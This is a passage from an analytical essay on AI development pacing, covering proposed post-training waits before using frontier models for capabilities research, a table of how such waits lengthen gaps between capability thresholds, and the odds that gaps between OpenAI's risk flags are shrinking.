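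*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Amodei proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying out a small one. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research into making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of around 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, for models with a large jump in capability.

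These proposals act directly on the feedback from AI research to everything else. At a doubled pace, OpenAI's 2024 baseline of about five months per generation of models shrinks to about 76 days. To estimate the effect on the gaps, the table shows how long it would then take to cover 7 points at 27 points a year, with a wait in every generation. All progress stops during the wait in one column and continues at the old rate of 14 points a year in the other.

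| Wait per generation | Progress stops during the wait | Progress continues at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 days | 96 days |
| 14 days | 114 days | 104 days |
| 60 days | 172 days | 132 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 150 days |

The second column is more realistic, but it probably still overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which also speeds up their work. By its figures, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the gap by about a week. The 1.9-fold acceleration shortens the gap from 182 days to 96, and a 90-day wait would bring it back to about five months, reversing a little over 60% of that reduction.

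Whether the wait works also depends on who enforces it. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The distinction is hard to draw even in good faith, because a model that helps researchers understand how another model works may also help them improve it. A wait at one company also doesn't slow down the others. OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

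The shared standards it proposes would require proof that safeguards are sufficient before progress past each threshold. The time between thresholds would then be the time to build the next model or the time to satisfy the conditions, whichever is longer. Faster progress would shorten only the time to build. If showing that a model can be monitored took eight months, the gap would be at least eight months, whatever v was.

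### A weak lean towards shorter gaps

The evidence favours shorter gaps for a given increase in general capability, at odds of perhaps two to one. Anthropic's acceleration shows up on its own index and, to a lesser extent, on Epoch AI's. Bottlenecks seem likely to limit the effect rather than cancel it. The odds are no higher mainly because Epoch AI's index for the whole industry has stayed close to a straight line since September 2024, and most of the gaps considered here are OpenAI's rather than Anthropic's.

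So far, the flags give little evidence that the gaps are shrinking. OpenAI's gap from biology to cyber was longer at High than at Medium. The intervals between all its High and Critical flags, in order, are 203, 208 and 77 days, but the last runs from Critical in cyber to High in self-improvement, two thresholds with no particular connection. Under the model of random arrivals used earlier, there is a 29% chance, given the first two intervals, that the third would be 77 days or less.

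For the warnings OpenAI has yet to issue, the odds of the gaps shrinking rather than growing are closer to even. The Critical thresholds for biology and self-improvement are both far above current capabilities, and the biology one depends on laboratory evidence that arrives slowly. OpenAI has also shown that it will stop work when a model worries it. Faster capability growth could still bring either warning within months, most plausibly the one for self-improvement, since progress there speeds up further progress.
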